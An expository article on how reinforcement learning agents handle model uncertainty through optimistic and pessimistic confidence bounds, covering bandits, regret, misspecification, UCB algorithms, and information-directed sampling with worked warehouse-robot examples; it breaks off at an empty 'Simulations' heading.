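# Optimism and pessimism under model uncertainty in reinforcement learning

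## Choosing actions with an uncertain model

A reinforcement learning agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as it can over time, where a reward is a number that scores the result of an action. The agent seldom knows exactly how its environment works. It has a model, or a set of possible models, and must act before it has enough data to tell which is right. Two approaches to this uncertainty recur in the theory. An optimistic agent acts as if the most favorable model still compatible with its data were true, while a pessimistic agent assumes the least favorable one.

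Suppose a warehouse robot can pick up parcels with a soft grip, which has worked in 6,000 of 10,000 attempts, or a hard grip, which has worked in 70 of 100. The hard grip has the better record, 70% against 60%, but after only 100 attempts its true success rate is still quite uncertain. An optimist picks the hard grip because its true rate could be far above 70%, while a pessimist stays with the soft grip because the hard grip's true rate could be below 60%.

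### Confidence intervals

To measure how much room each record leaves for luck, the robot needs an interval around each action's sample mean. For an action tried n times, the interval extends β/√n on either side of the mean. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) sets β = √(2 log(k/δ)), where k is the number of actions and δ is the acceptable probability of error. With two grips and δ = 0.05, β is about 2.72. The soft grip has a hundred times as many attempts as the other grip, so its interval is ten times narrower.

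| Grip | Attempts | Success rate so far | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.573 | 0.627 |
| Hard | 100 | 0.70 | 0.428 | 0.972 |

Optimism chooses the action with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), here the hard grip. Pessimism chooses the action with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB), here the soft grip. A greedy agent chooses the action with the highest sample mean. Xiao and colleagues express all three as one rule, which chooses the action with the largest sample mean plus α/√n. Setting α = β gives optimism, α = −β gives pessimism, and α = 0 gives the greedy choice. The robot switches to the soft grip when α falls below about −1.1, so only a fairly cautious agent gives up the hard grip. If the hard grip had worked only 55 times in 100, the greedy agent would have chosen the soft grip, but the optimist would still have chosen the hard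 one, whose upper bound would be 0.82.

These intervals contain the true rates "with high probability", a phrase that is easy to over-read. It makes a promise about the method. If someone could repeat the whole experiment many times, with fresh attempts each time, the intervals would contain the true rates of both grips in all but a fraction δ of the repetitions. In the rest, at least one interval would miss, and nothing in the data would give the miss away. (Strictly, a promise about both ends of every interval needs log(2k/δ), which raises β to 2.96. With 2.72 the guarantee is 90% rather than 95%. The choices in the table stay the same.)

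The guarantee also requires that the attempts be independent, that they come from a fixed distribution, and that the noise not produce extreme values much more often than a normal distribution would. If the parcels get heavier next month, the guarantee won't cover that month's attempts. An agent that recomputes its intervals after every attempt needs them to hold at every round, so they must be wider. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces k/δ with T²/δ in its optimistic algorithm, where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, this raises β from 2.72 to about 6.5.

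### Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

The robot faces a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward of the one it picked. The actions are called arms, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". After a soft grip, for example, the robot does not learn whether a hard grip would have held the same parcel.

Now suppose that the hard grip wears out the gripper. Each attempt then succeeds or fails, and also leaves the gripper sound or worn for the next attempt. This problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (sound, worn), actions (soft, hard), a reward for each action in each state, and fixed probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A bandit is an MDP with a single state.

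A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. For example, "grip hard while the gripper is sound and softly once it is worn" is a policy. A policy's value is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the discounted MDPs of Chen and colleagues, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and if no single reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The agent is now also uncertain about how fast the gripper wears out. An optimistic agent plans for the slowest wear consistent with the data, while a pessimistic agent plans for the fastest.

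Regret measures an agent's performance over T rounds of a bandit problem. It is T times the mean reward of the best arm, minus the sum of the mean rewards of the arms the agent chose. Suppose the true success rates are 0.60 for the soft grip and 0.50 for the hard grip. A robot that uses the hard grip on 200 of the next 1,000 parcels has a regret of 200 × 0.10, or 20 parcels. If it keeps using the hard grip on every fifth parcel forever, its regret grows linearly, by an average of 0.02 parcels per round. If it uses the hard grip less and less often, the average regret per round can go to zero. The robot cannot compute its regret because it does not know the true success rates.

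Simple regret is the loss from one final choice. A robot that permanently chooses the hard grip loses 0.10 per parcel. Xiao and colleagues average this loss over the datasets that chance might have produced, so if one dataset in four would lead the robot to choose the hard grip, its simple regret is 0.025.

Regret over many rounds suits online learning, in which the agent's own actions produce its data. A robot that learns on the job can try the hard grip on a few parcels to learn about it. Simple regret suits offline learning, where the agent must choose a policy from a fixed dataset. A new robot might have only its predecessor's log, and if that log contains three hard grips, the robot cannot collect more before choosing its policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an analyst who receives such a log and cannot change the choices that produced it.

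### Three kinds of ignorance

So far "uncertainty" has covered several different things. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, divides them into risk, ambiguity and misspecification, following Hansen and Marinacci (2016). An urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 illustrates the division. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

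Risk is noise in outcomes. Even someone who knew the exact number of black balls would not know the colour of the next ball drawn. Someone who does not know the number also faces ambiguity, because they do not know which of the 61 candidate models, from no black balls to 60, is true. Under misspecification, none of the candidates is true. For example, a few of the balls might be green, or the black ones might be heavier and sink to the bottom, out of reach.

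The urn also shows how optimism and pessimism apply to whole models. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 under every candidate model, while a bet on black wins with a probability between 0 and 2/3, depending on the model. An optimist judges each bet by the model most favorable to it and so chooses black, while a pessimist uses the least favorable model and chooses red. Formenti notes that many people also choose red.

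More data affects noise, ambiguity and misspecification differently. Each draw is still noisy, but the noise averages out over many draws. Ambiguity shrinks as repeated draws rule out candidate models. Misspecification remains, because another thousand draws only narrow the choice among 61 wrong models. The robot has the same problem if it assumes each grip has one fixed success rate, when the hard grip actually works on dry cardboard and crushes damp boxes.

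Decision theory has mostly followed the statistician Abraham Wald in assuming that the decision maker's set of candidate models includes the correct one. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. Its decision maker considers every probability distribution, including those outside the set, and judges an act by its worst case after adding a penalty that grows with the distribution's distance from the nearest candidate. With an infinite penalty, the rule reduces to ordinary pessimism over the candidates. As the penalty falls, the decision maker guards more against the possibility that all the candidates are wrong. The paper derives this pessimistic rule from axioms about what a cautious person would prefer, which don't establish how much reward a learning agent would collect by following it.

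### Fitting a line to a curve

George Box, quoted by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, thought it "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad", meaning that large model errors deserve more attention than small ones. The approximation error, ε, is one measure of how wrong the agent's best-fitting model is. Each candidate model has a largest gap, across all actions, between the value it predicts and the true value, and ε is the smallest of these largest gaps. When the agent's set of models includes the true one, a condition known as realizability, ε is zero.

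Suppose the agent chooses an action x between −1 and 1, and the true mean reward is x². The mean reward is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle, but the agent models it only with straight lines. The line with the smallest worst-case error is flat at height 1/2, and it is off by 1/2 in the middle and at both ends. So ε = 1/2, which is large when the best action's mean reward is 1.

An agent that learns from data will usually not arrive at that line. As its data grow, its estimate approaches the pseudo-true model, the candidate closest to the truth on the data the agent collects. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability, over observations drawn from the truth. For normally distributed noise of a fixed size, the line with the smallest divergence also has the smallest average squared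 gap, so ordinary least squares will find it. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) works this out for the same curve, with the data spread evenly over three different ranges.

| Where the data lie | Best-fitting line | Fitted value at x = −1 | At x = 0 | At x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 to 1 | x − 1/6 | −1.17 | −0.17 | 0.83 |
| −1 to 0 | −x − 1/6 | 0.83 | −0.17 | −1.17 |
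| *True value* | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row uses the same curve and the same set of models. Only the location of the data differs, and this changes which action looks best. With data from the whole range, every setting looks equally good. If the data come only from the right half, x = −1 looks like the worst setting, although it is one of the two best.

Confidence intervals do not help here. After 10,000 observations between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 1, an interval computed from the linear model at x = −1 extends only about 0.14 to either side of −1.17, although the true reward there is 1. Given a choice between x = −1 and x = 0.5, where the true reward is 0.25, optimistic and pessimistic agents both choose x = 0.5. More data from between 0 and 1 will make both more confident in that choice.

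This dependence on the data's location arises only when the model is misspecified. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) points out that if the true relationship is a straight line, the best-fitting line is the same wherever the data fall. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the point to models other than lines, noting that a misspecified model's parameters need adjusting whenever the data's location changes. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) observes that two studies can therefore use the same model, reach different estimates and both be sound.

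The agent often would not notice that its model is wrong. *Models as Approximations I* also warns that a model is more likely to look correct over a narrow range of data, and this happens with the dial. Each reward is the sum of the line's value, the line's error at that setting and the noise, but the agent sees the error and the noise only added together. The best line's average squared error is about 0.09 over the whole range and below 0.006 over the right half, while the noise variance is 1. An agent that stays in the right half therefore has a model that fits its own experience almost perfectly. In online learning the problem is also circular, because the fitted model guides the actions, the actions determine where the data lie, and the data determine the fit.

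### Linear features

Many results about misspecification use linear models, which generalize the straight line. A linear model describes each action a by d numbers, its features φ₁(a), …, φ_d(a), and approximates the action's value by the weighted sum θ₁φ₁(a) + … + θ_dφ_d(a). The agent has to learn only the weights θ. A straight line is the case d = 2, with features 1 and x, and its two weights are the height and slope. In an MDP, the features describe a state and an action together, and the weighted sum approximates the value of taking that action in that state.

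"Linear" means linear in the weights, so the features can be any nonlinear functions of the input. Adding x² as a third feature in the dial example makes the model fit exactly, with ε = 0, but it is hard to know in advance that x² is the feature to add.

Features let the agent use one action's data to learn about others. A robot with a million possible grips cannot try each of them a hundred times, but it can estimate twenty weights. With one feature per action, the model reduces to the simple bandit, which keeps a separate average for every arm and has no approximation error. Chen and colleagues keep to the corresponding case for MDPs, with finitely many states and actions and no features. The intervals for the two grips are also of this kind, since each is computed from that grip's data alone. An interval from a linear model with few features also uses data from other actions, and its guarantee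 holds only if the weighted sum can match the true values or the agent widens the interval to allow for ε.

### Which stance, and when

In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) summarize the usual advice that optimism is the natural approach online and pessimism is preferred offline. An optimistic agent that overrates an action online will try it and discover the error. An agent with fixed data can't correct itself this way, so it does better to avoid actions it can't evaluate reliably. But both arguments require bounds that contain the truth, and the bounds produced in the right half of the dial did not. The remaining question is which approach is right under which assumptions, and how much each one harms an agent whose models are all wrong.

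## The argument for optimism when the agent can keep learning

An agent that gathers its own data finds out when it has overrated an arm, but not always when it has underrated one. It may stop trying an underrated arm, and then it gets no new results that could raise its estimate.

Suppose arm A has succeeded in 240 of 400 trials, and a new arm, B, has a true success rate of 0.75. B has about a 26% chance of succeeding at most twice in its first four trials. If that happens, a greedy agent goes back to A, whose average is 0.60, and will almost certainly never try B again. It then loses about 0.15 per round, so its regret grows linearly. An optimist with β = 2.716, the value for two arms and δ = 0.05, would keep trying B, because even after four failures in a row B's upper bound would be 1.36, compared with 0.74 for A.

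### Upper confidence bounds since 1985

The idea of comparing arms by upper confidence bounds goes back to Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, who had in mind a doctor choosing among treatments for a long sequence of patients. They proved that any rule that does well on every problem in their class must keep trying the worse arms, and that its regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The rate depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arms' reward distributions. For two grips with success rates of 0.60 and 0.50, the bound is about 113 more trials of the worse grip for each tenfold increase in rounds.

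Lai and Robbins also gave a rule that attains this limit in the long run. It keeps track of a leader, the arm with the best average among those it has tried often enough, and considers the arms in turn as challengers. It tries a challenger if the challenger's upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's average. Lai, in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (1987), simplified the rules. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, then analyzed UCB1, which tries each arm once and afterwards picks the arm with the highest value of

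sample mean + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n the number of times the agent has tried that arm. Their logarithmic bound on regret holds after any number of rounds, and they assume only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each arm's expected reward stays the same whatever happened before.

Similar algorithms for MDPs followed. R-MAX (2002) treats any action it has tried too few times in a given state as if it led to the maximum reward. UCRL (2006) and UCRL2 (2010) build confidence sets for the transition probabilities. The bandit algorithms LinUCB (2010) and OFUL (2011) build confidence sets for the weights of a linear reward model.

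### Why the losses stay small

Write r(a) for β/√n, half the width of arm a's interval. Suppose every interval contains its arm's true mean μ. Let a be the arm the optimist chooses and a\* the best arm. Then

μ(a\*) ≤ UCB(a\*) ≤ UCB(a) ≤ μ(a) + 2r(a).

The first inequality holds because the best arm's interval contains its true mean, and the second because the agent chose the arm with the highest upper bound. The third holds because the sample mean of a is at most r(a) above the true mean, and the upper bound adds another r(a). So the agent loses at most 2r(a) in that round, which is the width of the chosen arm's interval.

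The result does not depend on the width of the best arm's interval, so the agent can keep its losses small without ever estimating the best arm precisely. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that either the chosen arm is nearly as good as the best one, or the chosen arm's interval is wide. A wide interval cannot last, because every trial of the arm narrows it.

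If the agent has tried an arm n times by the end, the inequality applied to the last trial shows that the arm's gap, the difference between its mean and the best arm's, is at most about 2β/√n. The gap is the same in every round, so the n trials together add at most about 2β√n to the total regret. The sum of √n over K arms is largest when the agent divides its T rounds equally among them, and then it equals √(KT), so the total regret is at most about 2β√(KT). Intervals that hold at every round need a β of order √(log T), which makes the regret of order √(KT log T).

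With two arms, 10,000 rounds and the wider intervals of Chen and colleagues (β about 6.5), the bound is about 1,850 units, or 0.19 per round. With a million rounds, β rises to 7.8 and the bound to about 22,100, which is only 0.02 per round. No algorithm can improve on the √(KT) rate across all bandit problems, except by removing the logarithmic factor.

When the gaps are large, the same inequality gives a much better bound. An arm with gap Δ can be chosen only while 2β/√n is at least Δ, so it is tried at most about 4β²/Δ² times and adds at most about 4β²/Δ to the regret, which grows only with the logarithm of T. This bound becomes useless when Δ is tiny, but then each wrong choice adds very little regret, and the √(KT log T) bound covers that case.

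Other methods can reach the same rate. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves an equivalent regret bound for successive elimination, which tries the arms in turn and drops one when its upper confidence bound falls below another arm's lower confidence bound. An agent that fixes its amount of exploration in advance and then commits to the arm with the best average reward has a worse regret bound, of order T^(2/3) ignoring logarithms. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

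Optimistic algorithms also did not always perform best in experiments. Auer and colleagues ran several algorithms on seven problems with 2 or 10 arms, for 100,000 rounds each. When tuned separately for each problem, a mostly greedy rule that picks a random arm with a probability that falls over time performed best on most of them. But its performance dropped quickly when the tuning was off. They also gave it the gap between the two best arms, which a real agent would not know. A tuned version of UCB1 did about as well in most cases without that information, although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

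The √(KT) bound is uninformative when there are very many arms. If a robot chooses among a million grips over a million rounds, √(KT) equals T, and the robot could lose that much by failing every time. With linear features, LinUCB and OFUL give an arm a wide interval when its features differ from those of the arms tried so far. *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* (2020) uses the same optimism argument to show that their regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms, where d is the number of features. For 20 features and a million rounds, d√T is 20,000, but this bound assumes that the linear model is correct.

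### An optimist that is wrong about an arm

Suppose arm A again has 400 trials and a mean of 0.60, but B has succeeded in three of its first four trials. B's average is 0.75 and its interval extends 1.358 to either side, so its upper bound is 2.108. A's upper bound is 0.736, so the optimist tries B. Capping B's bound at 1, the highest possible success rate, would not change the choice.

Suppose B's true mean is only 0.5, and its average soon settles there. If β stays at 2.716, B's upper bound after n trials is 0.5 + 2.716/√n. This bound is still 1.04 after 25 trials and 0.77 after 100, and it falls below A's upper bound of 0.736 at 133 trials. By then the optimist has tried B another 129 times. If A's true mean is 0.60, each of those trials loses 0.1 units of reward on average, for a total of about 13.

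The agent will try B again later, because each new trial of A narrows A's interval and lowers its upper bound until B's upper bound is higher again. But the agent goes back to B less and less often, and with β fixed it never tries B more than about 738 times. With the wider intervals, where β = 6.5, the agent first goes back to A after about 235 trials of B instead of 133.

### Exploration bonuses in MDPs

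In an MDP, the action most worth trying may be several steps away. Chen and colleagues analyze an algorithm from 2017 that handles this, upper confidence bound value iteration (UCB-VI). The agent acts in episodes of H steps, each with a fresh starting state. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and uses these frequencies as its estimated transition probabilities. Before every episode it plans backward from the last step, computing for each state s and action a

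Q(s, a) = reward + estimated average of V(next state) + bonus(s, a).

V(next state) is the highest Q-value in the next state at the following step. The simplest bonus is of order H/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that step. This bonus is like β/√n in a bandit, but scaled up by H because a wrong guess about the next state can affect all the remaining rewards. The algorithm caps each Q-value at H, the largest total reward possible in an episode when each reward is at most 1. During the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

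Because V already contains the bonuses of later steps, a bonus in a distant state raises the value of every action that leads toward it. Suppose a robot has three steps per episode. It can work at its dock for a reward of 0.1 per step, or 0.3 in all, or it can spend two steps without reward going to a storeroom and pick one item there on the third. It has picked in the storeroom four times, with an average reward of 0.2, and the bonus is 0.8/√N, or 0.4 after four picks. It has tried everything else often enough that the other bonuses are close to zero. Planning backward, the robot values picking in the storeroom at 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. That value carries back through the corridor to the first step, so the robot leaves the dock because leaving is valued at 0.6 and staying at 0.3.

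If the reward for picking stays at 0.2, the bonus falls to 0.1 after 64 picks, and the robot then values the trip no more than working. By that point it has made another 60 trips, each earning 0.1 less than working would have. A robot that added bonuses only to the actions available at its current location would never have left the dock, because it already knows both the work there and the way to the corridor.

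UCRL and UCRL2 instead apply optimism to whole models. They keep a set of plausible MDPs and follow the policy that is best in the most favorable one. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), this works because either the model is right and the agent collects the high reward it predicts, or the agent soon finds that the model is wrong and removes it from the set. A wrong model can remain in the set if it correctly predicts the reward of the policy the agent follows. This does no harm if the true model is also in the set, because the predicted reward is then at least as high as the best policy's true value.

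The regret proof for UCB-VI resembles the one for bandits. If the agent's value estimates are never too low, its loss in an episode is at most the amount by which it overestimated the value of its own policy. That amount depends mainly on the bonuses along the path it took, which shrink as it visits the same states and actions more often. With S states, A actions and E episodes of H steps, the regret bound is of order √(SAH³E) once E is large enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The analysis of UCRL2 gives a bound that is larger by a factor of at least H√S in this setting, or about 63 for 10 states and 20 steps.

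### What optimism requires

The argument rests on four premises, the first of which is that the confidence set contains the truth. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, shows that for a range of optimistic algorithms this is the only step that involves probability, and the rest is algebra. He chooses δ so that the chance that any interval misses the true value is at most 1/T. Even if a miss led to a full unit of regret in each of the T rounds, this would add at most one unit to the expected regret.

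This calculation only accounts for intervals that miss the true value by chance. If the model class excludes the truth, the intervals can miss in every repetition of the experiment, and Krishnamurthy notes that standard linear algorithms can then have linear regret. An upper bound that is too high leads to extra trials, which can correct it. But if the best arm's upper bound falls below another arm's true mean, the agent may stop trying the best arm altogether. UCB1 partly protects against this because the ln t in its bonus slowly raises the upper bound of any arm that isn't being tried.

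Optimism also requires that trying an action reduce the uncertainty that made it attractive. This always happens in an ordinary bandit, where the confidence interval narrows as 1/√n. But suppose the hard grip might damage goods inside sealed boxes, and the robot never learns whether it did. In the most favorable model there is no damage, and no number of trials will rule that model out, so an optimistic robot could go on using the hard grip forever.

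Errors must also be recoverable. In a bandit, a bad choice wastes one round and leaves the same arms available for the next. With UCB-VI, each episode begins from a fresh starting state. UCRL2 assumes an MDP in which the agent can get back to any state that matters in the long run. These guarantees don't cover permanent errors, such as a robot breaking its only gripper.

Finally, the agent needs enough time to use what it learns. Sentenac and colleagues describe an agent that has plenty of data on every arm but one and only a single round to play. UCB picks the unexplored arm, even if some others are known to be good. With more rounds, the possible gain grows much faster than the possible loss. The table compares the optimist with an agent that always chooses A. The comparison starts from B's four trials, with β fixed at 2.716 and both arms' averages fixed at their true means.

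| Rounds left | Result if B's true mean is 0.5 | Result if B's true mean is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | loses 10 | gains 10 |
| 1,000 | loses about 23 | gains 100 |
| 10,000 | loses about 45 | gains about 994 |

With 100 rounds left, trying B increases expected reward only if B is more likely than not to be the better arm, but with 10,000 left, a one-in-twenty chance is enough. Wider intervals make exploration lose more reward when B is worse. With β = 6.5, the last row becomes a loss of about 150 if B is worse or a gain of about 890 if it is better.

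Learning in an MDP can take far longer. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, the UCB-VI bound on average loss takes about 320,000 episodes to fall to one unit per episode, out of a possible 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. Chen and colleagues note that UCB-VI's guarantee reaches the optimal rate only after a burn-in of order S³AH³ episodes, which is 32 million here. A later algorithm, MVP, removes the burn-in, but its bound still takes about 320,000 episodes to fall to the same level.

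## Problems where optimism is far from optimal although the model is right

An optimistic algorithm never tries an arm whose upper bound is below another arm's, even if the trial would help show which of the other arms is best. This does no harm in an ordinary bandit, because a trial of one arm gives no information about the others. But in a linear model every trial gives information about the shared weights, and learning them with the least regret can require trying an arm known to be bad.

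### A three-arm example

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) show in *The End of Optimism?* that optimism can be far from optimal with only three arms and two features. Suppose a robot's grip combines gentle and hard pressure, and a grip's mean reward is θ₁ times the amount of gentle pressure plus θ₂ times the amount of hard pressure. The true weights are θ = (1, 0), so hard pressure contributes nothing.

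| Arm | Features (gentle, hard) | Mean reward | Loss per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Informative arm | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Close arm | (1 − ε, αε) | 1 − ε | ε |

The constants α and ε set the position of the close arm, with α above 1 and ε small. This ε is not the approximation error, which is zero because the linear model is correct. With α = 2 and ε = 0.01, the close arm is (0.99, 0.02) and has a mean reward of 0.99. The noise is normal with standard deviation 1.

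The agent plays the best arm, (1, 0), often and so learns θ₁ well, but θ₂, the effect of hard pressure, is harder to learn. The agent needs to know θ₂ because if it were above 1/2, the close arm's reward of 0.99 + 0.02θ₂ would be higher than the best arm's reward of 1. A trial of the informative arm gives θ₂ plus noise. The noise is the same for the close arm, but θ₂ changes its reward by only 0.02θ₂, so the agent needs 2,500 trials of the close arm to learn as much about θ₂ as it would from one trial of the informative arm. Those 2,500 trials lose 25 units of reward in total, while the single trial of the informative arm loses 1.

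### The lowest achievable regret

Lattimore and Szepesvári derive the lowest regret that a consistent algorithm can reach over a long run of n rounds. An algorithm is consistent if its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n on every problem in the class. This condition excludes an agent that always plays (1, 0), which has no regret here but would have linear regret if θ₂ were large.

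Let w(x) log n be the number of times the agent tries arm x, where log is the natural logarithm, and let Δ(x) be the arm's gap. The lowest regret is log n times the solution of this problem:

minimize Σ w(x)Δ(x), subject to xᵀH⁻¹x ≤ Δ(x)²/2 for every suboptimal arm x, where H = Σ w(x)xxᵀ.

The variance of the least-squares estimate of arm x's mean is xᵀH⁻¹x / log n. The constraint therefore requires the agent to estimate each suboptimal arm's mean precisely enough to be confident that the arm isn't the best. An arm with a small gap needs a very precise estimate.

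Trials of the best arm lose nothing, so the agent can have as many as it likes and θ₁ is effectively known. Write w_I for the weight on the informative arm and w_C for the weight on the close arm. The precision of the estimate of θ₂ is then proportional to w_I + α²ε²w_C. The close arm's constraint becomes

α²ε² / (w_I + α²ε²w_C) ≤ ε²/2, or w_I + α²ε²w_C ≥ 2α².

The informative arm's own constraint only requires the same sum to be at least 2, which is weaker because α is above 1.

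If the agent uses only the informative arm to learn θ₂, it needs w_I = 2α². Each trial adds 1 to the regret, so the regret is 2α² log n. If the informative arm is not available, the agent needs w_C = 2/ε². Each trial then adds ε, so the regret is (2/ε) log n. Using the informative arm gives lower regret whenever ε is below 1/α². With α = 2 and ε = 0.01, the regret is 8 log n with the informative arm and 200 log n without it. Removing the arm with the lowest reward therefore multiplies the regret by 25, and this ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks.

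For comparison, a UCB algorithm that ignores the features and keeps a separate average for each arm can reach (2 + 2/ε) log n, or 202 log n.

### Why optimism and Thompson sampling stop too early

Suppose the agent's estimates equal the true values and its confidence set is about as narrow as a valid one can be. After N trials of the informative arm, the interval for its mean extends about √(2 log n / N) to either side of zero. After 2 log n trials, the informative arm's upper bound has therefore fallen to 1. The best arm's upper bound is at least 1, so the optimist stops trying the informative arm.

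By then it has only a quarter of the evidence it needs. Values of θ₂ between 1/2 and 1 are still plausible, and they would make the close arm better than (1, 0). So the optimist keeps trying the close arm, and needs about 15,000 log n trials of it to gather the rest. It loses about 150 log n doing this, compared with the optimal 8 log n.

A wider confidence set would not help. An optimistic algorithm would try the informative arm more often, but it would also need proportionally more evidence before it stopped playing the close arm.

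The formal proof allows for errors in the estimates. It assumes that the confidence set lies inside the usual ellipsoid around the least-squares estimate, with a squared radius of c log n for a constant c. As long as the set contains the true weights, the informative arm's upper bound is at most twice the half-width of its interval, so the bound falls below 1 after about 4c log n trials. Lattimore and Szepesvári then set α = 8c, so that an agent relying on the informative arm would need 128c² log n trials. The optimist stops trying that arm long before then, and its regret is at least of order (log n)/ε. With a small enough ε, this regret exceeds the optimal regret by any chosen factor.

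Thompson sampling fails on the same example. It draws a set of weights from its posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data so far, and plays the arm that is best under those weights. It tries the informative arm only if the drawn θ₂ is at least as large as the drawn θ₁. Once it has tried that arm some multiple of log n times, such draws are extremely rare.

### Partial monitoring

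In the three-arm example the optimist eventually finds the best arm, but it may never do so in partial monitoring, a more general class of problems in which the agent may not observe the reward of even the action it took.

Suppose the robot whose hard grip might damage goods inside sealed boxes can now open a box to check, but then cannot sell the contents. It knows that the soft grip damages 5% of the goods, while the hard grip may damage anything from 0% to 10%. Opening a box is worse than shipping it under every candidate model, so an optimistic robot never opens one and keeps using the hard grip. If the true rate is 10%, it damages 50 more parcels per thousand than it would with the soft grip, and its regret grows linearly.

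Opening 300 boxes packed with the hard grip would measure a 10% damage rate with a standard error of under 2 percentage points. The savings from switching grips would cover the cost of opening the boxes after about 6,000 parcels. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that researchers already knew that optimism fails in partial monitoring. Their own example shows a milder failure in a problem barely more complicated than an ordinary bandit.

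### Putting a price on information

To do better, an agent has to compare the reward it gives up with what it learns. One way is to estimate the gaps, solve the optimization problem above with those estimates, and try each arm as often as the solution prescribes. The agent then compares arms by the reward lost per unit of useful evidence, which is 25 times higher for the close arm than for the informative one.

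Lattimore and Szepesvári's own algorithm does this in three phases. It first tries a small set of arms √(log n) times each, rounded up, choosing the set so that every other arm is a linear combination of them with coefficients between −1 and 1. It then follows the solution computed from the resulting estimates. If later estimates move too far from the first ones, it discards its data and switches to UCB. The algorithm achieves the lowest possible regret as n goes to infinity, but Lattimore and Szepesvári call the strategy "extraordinarily naive", and it makes its early decisions from very little data. In a million rounds of the three-arm problem, the first phase consists of four trials each of (1, 0) and (0, 1). With unit noise, the agent would then rank the close arm above the best arm about 19% of the time.

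Information-directed sampling (IDS) makes the comparison afresh as it learns. Russo and Van Roy introduced it for Bayesian agents in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014). Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, developed a version for linear bandits that does not need a prior. It chooses probabilities for the arms that minimize

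(expected regret)² / expected information gain.

The regret here is an estimate with an allowance for uncertainty. The information gain measures how much an observation would help rule out weights under which some other arm is best.

Suppose the agent estimates the weights correctly and the allowance is 0.02. The estimated regrets are then 0.02 for the best arm, 0.03 for the close arm and 1.02 for the informative arm. The nearest weights that would make the close arm as good as (1, 0) have θ₂ = 1/2. Each arm's information gain is half the squared difference between its mean under those weights and its mean under the current estimate, apart from a term that matters mainly in early rounds.

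| Choice | Expected regret | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm only | 0.02 | 0 | infinite |
| Close arm only | 0.03 | 0.00005 | 18 |
| Best arm 98%, informative arm 2% | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.64 |

The agent tries the informative arm about once in 50 rounds, even though that arm is certain to give a poor reward. When the evidence has ruled out every alternative with enough confidence, the agent plays the arm it believes is best. It keeps checking whether it is still confident enough, because the required level of confidence rises slowly with time.

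Kirschner and colleagues prove that this algorithm attains the lowest possible regret in the long run. It also has a worst-case regret bound of order d√n log n, matching the best known bound for LinUCB. The proof of the worst-case bound uses optimism. The arm that UCB would choose always has a ratio of at most 2, so the smallest ratio is also at most 2.

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, which extends the comparison to general model classes, including those for MDPs. The coefficient depends on a class of candidate models, a reference model (the agent's current estimate), and a number γ that sets the weight on information. For given action probabilities, a candidate model's score is the expected regret under that model minus γ times the expected statistical distance between its observations and those of the reference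 model. The agent chooses the probabilities that minimize the highest score, and that minimum is the coefficient. Large regret under a candidate model is therefore acceptable if observations would quickly distinguish that model from the reference model.

The resulting algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, has regret of at most about T times the coefficient plus γ times an estimation error. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) bounds that error by log |M| for a class of |M| models. The coefficient also gives a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm, so it measures how hard a problem is as well as guiding exploration. The upper and lower bounds differ by the estimation term.

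*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* uses the same approach for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information about each case before acting. Optimism can fail in this setting when the model class is more general than the linear class. SquareCB, the alternative, fits a reward model by ordinary regression and gives each arm a probability that falls as its estimated gap grows. In one common form, each arm other than the apparent best has probability 1/(K + γ × gap). With K = 3 arms and γ = 1,000, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the informative arm and 1 in 13 for the close arm. SquareCB never drops an arm completely. Companies including Uber and Expedia have used it or its exploration rule.

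### Simulations

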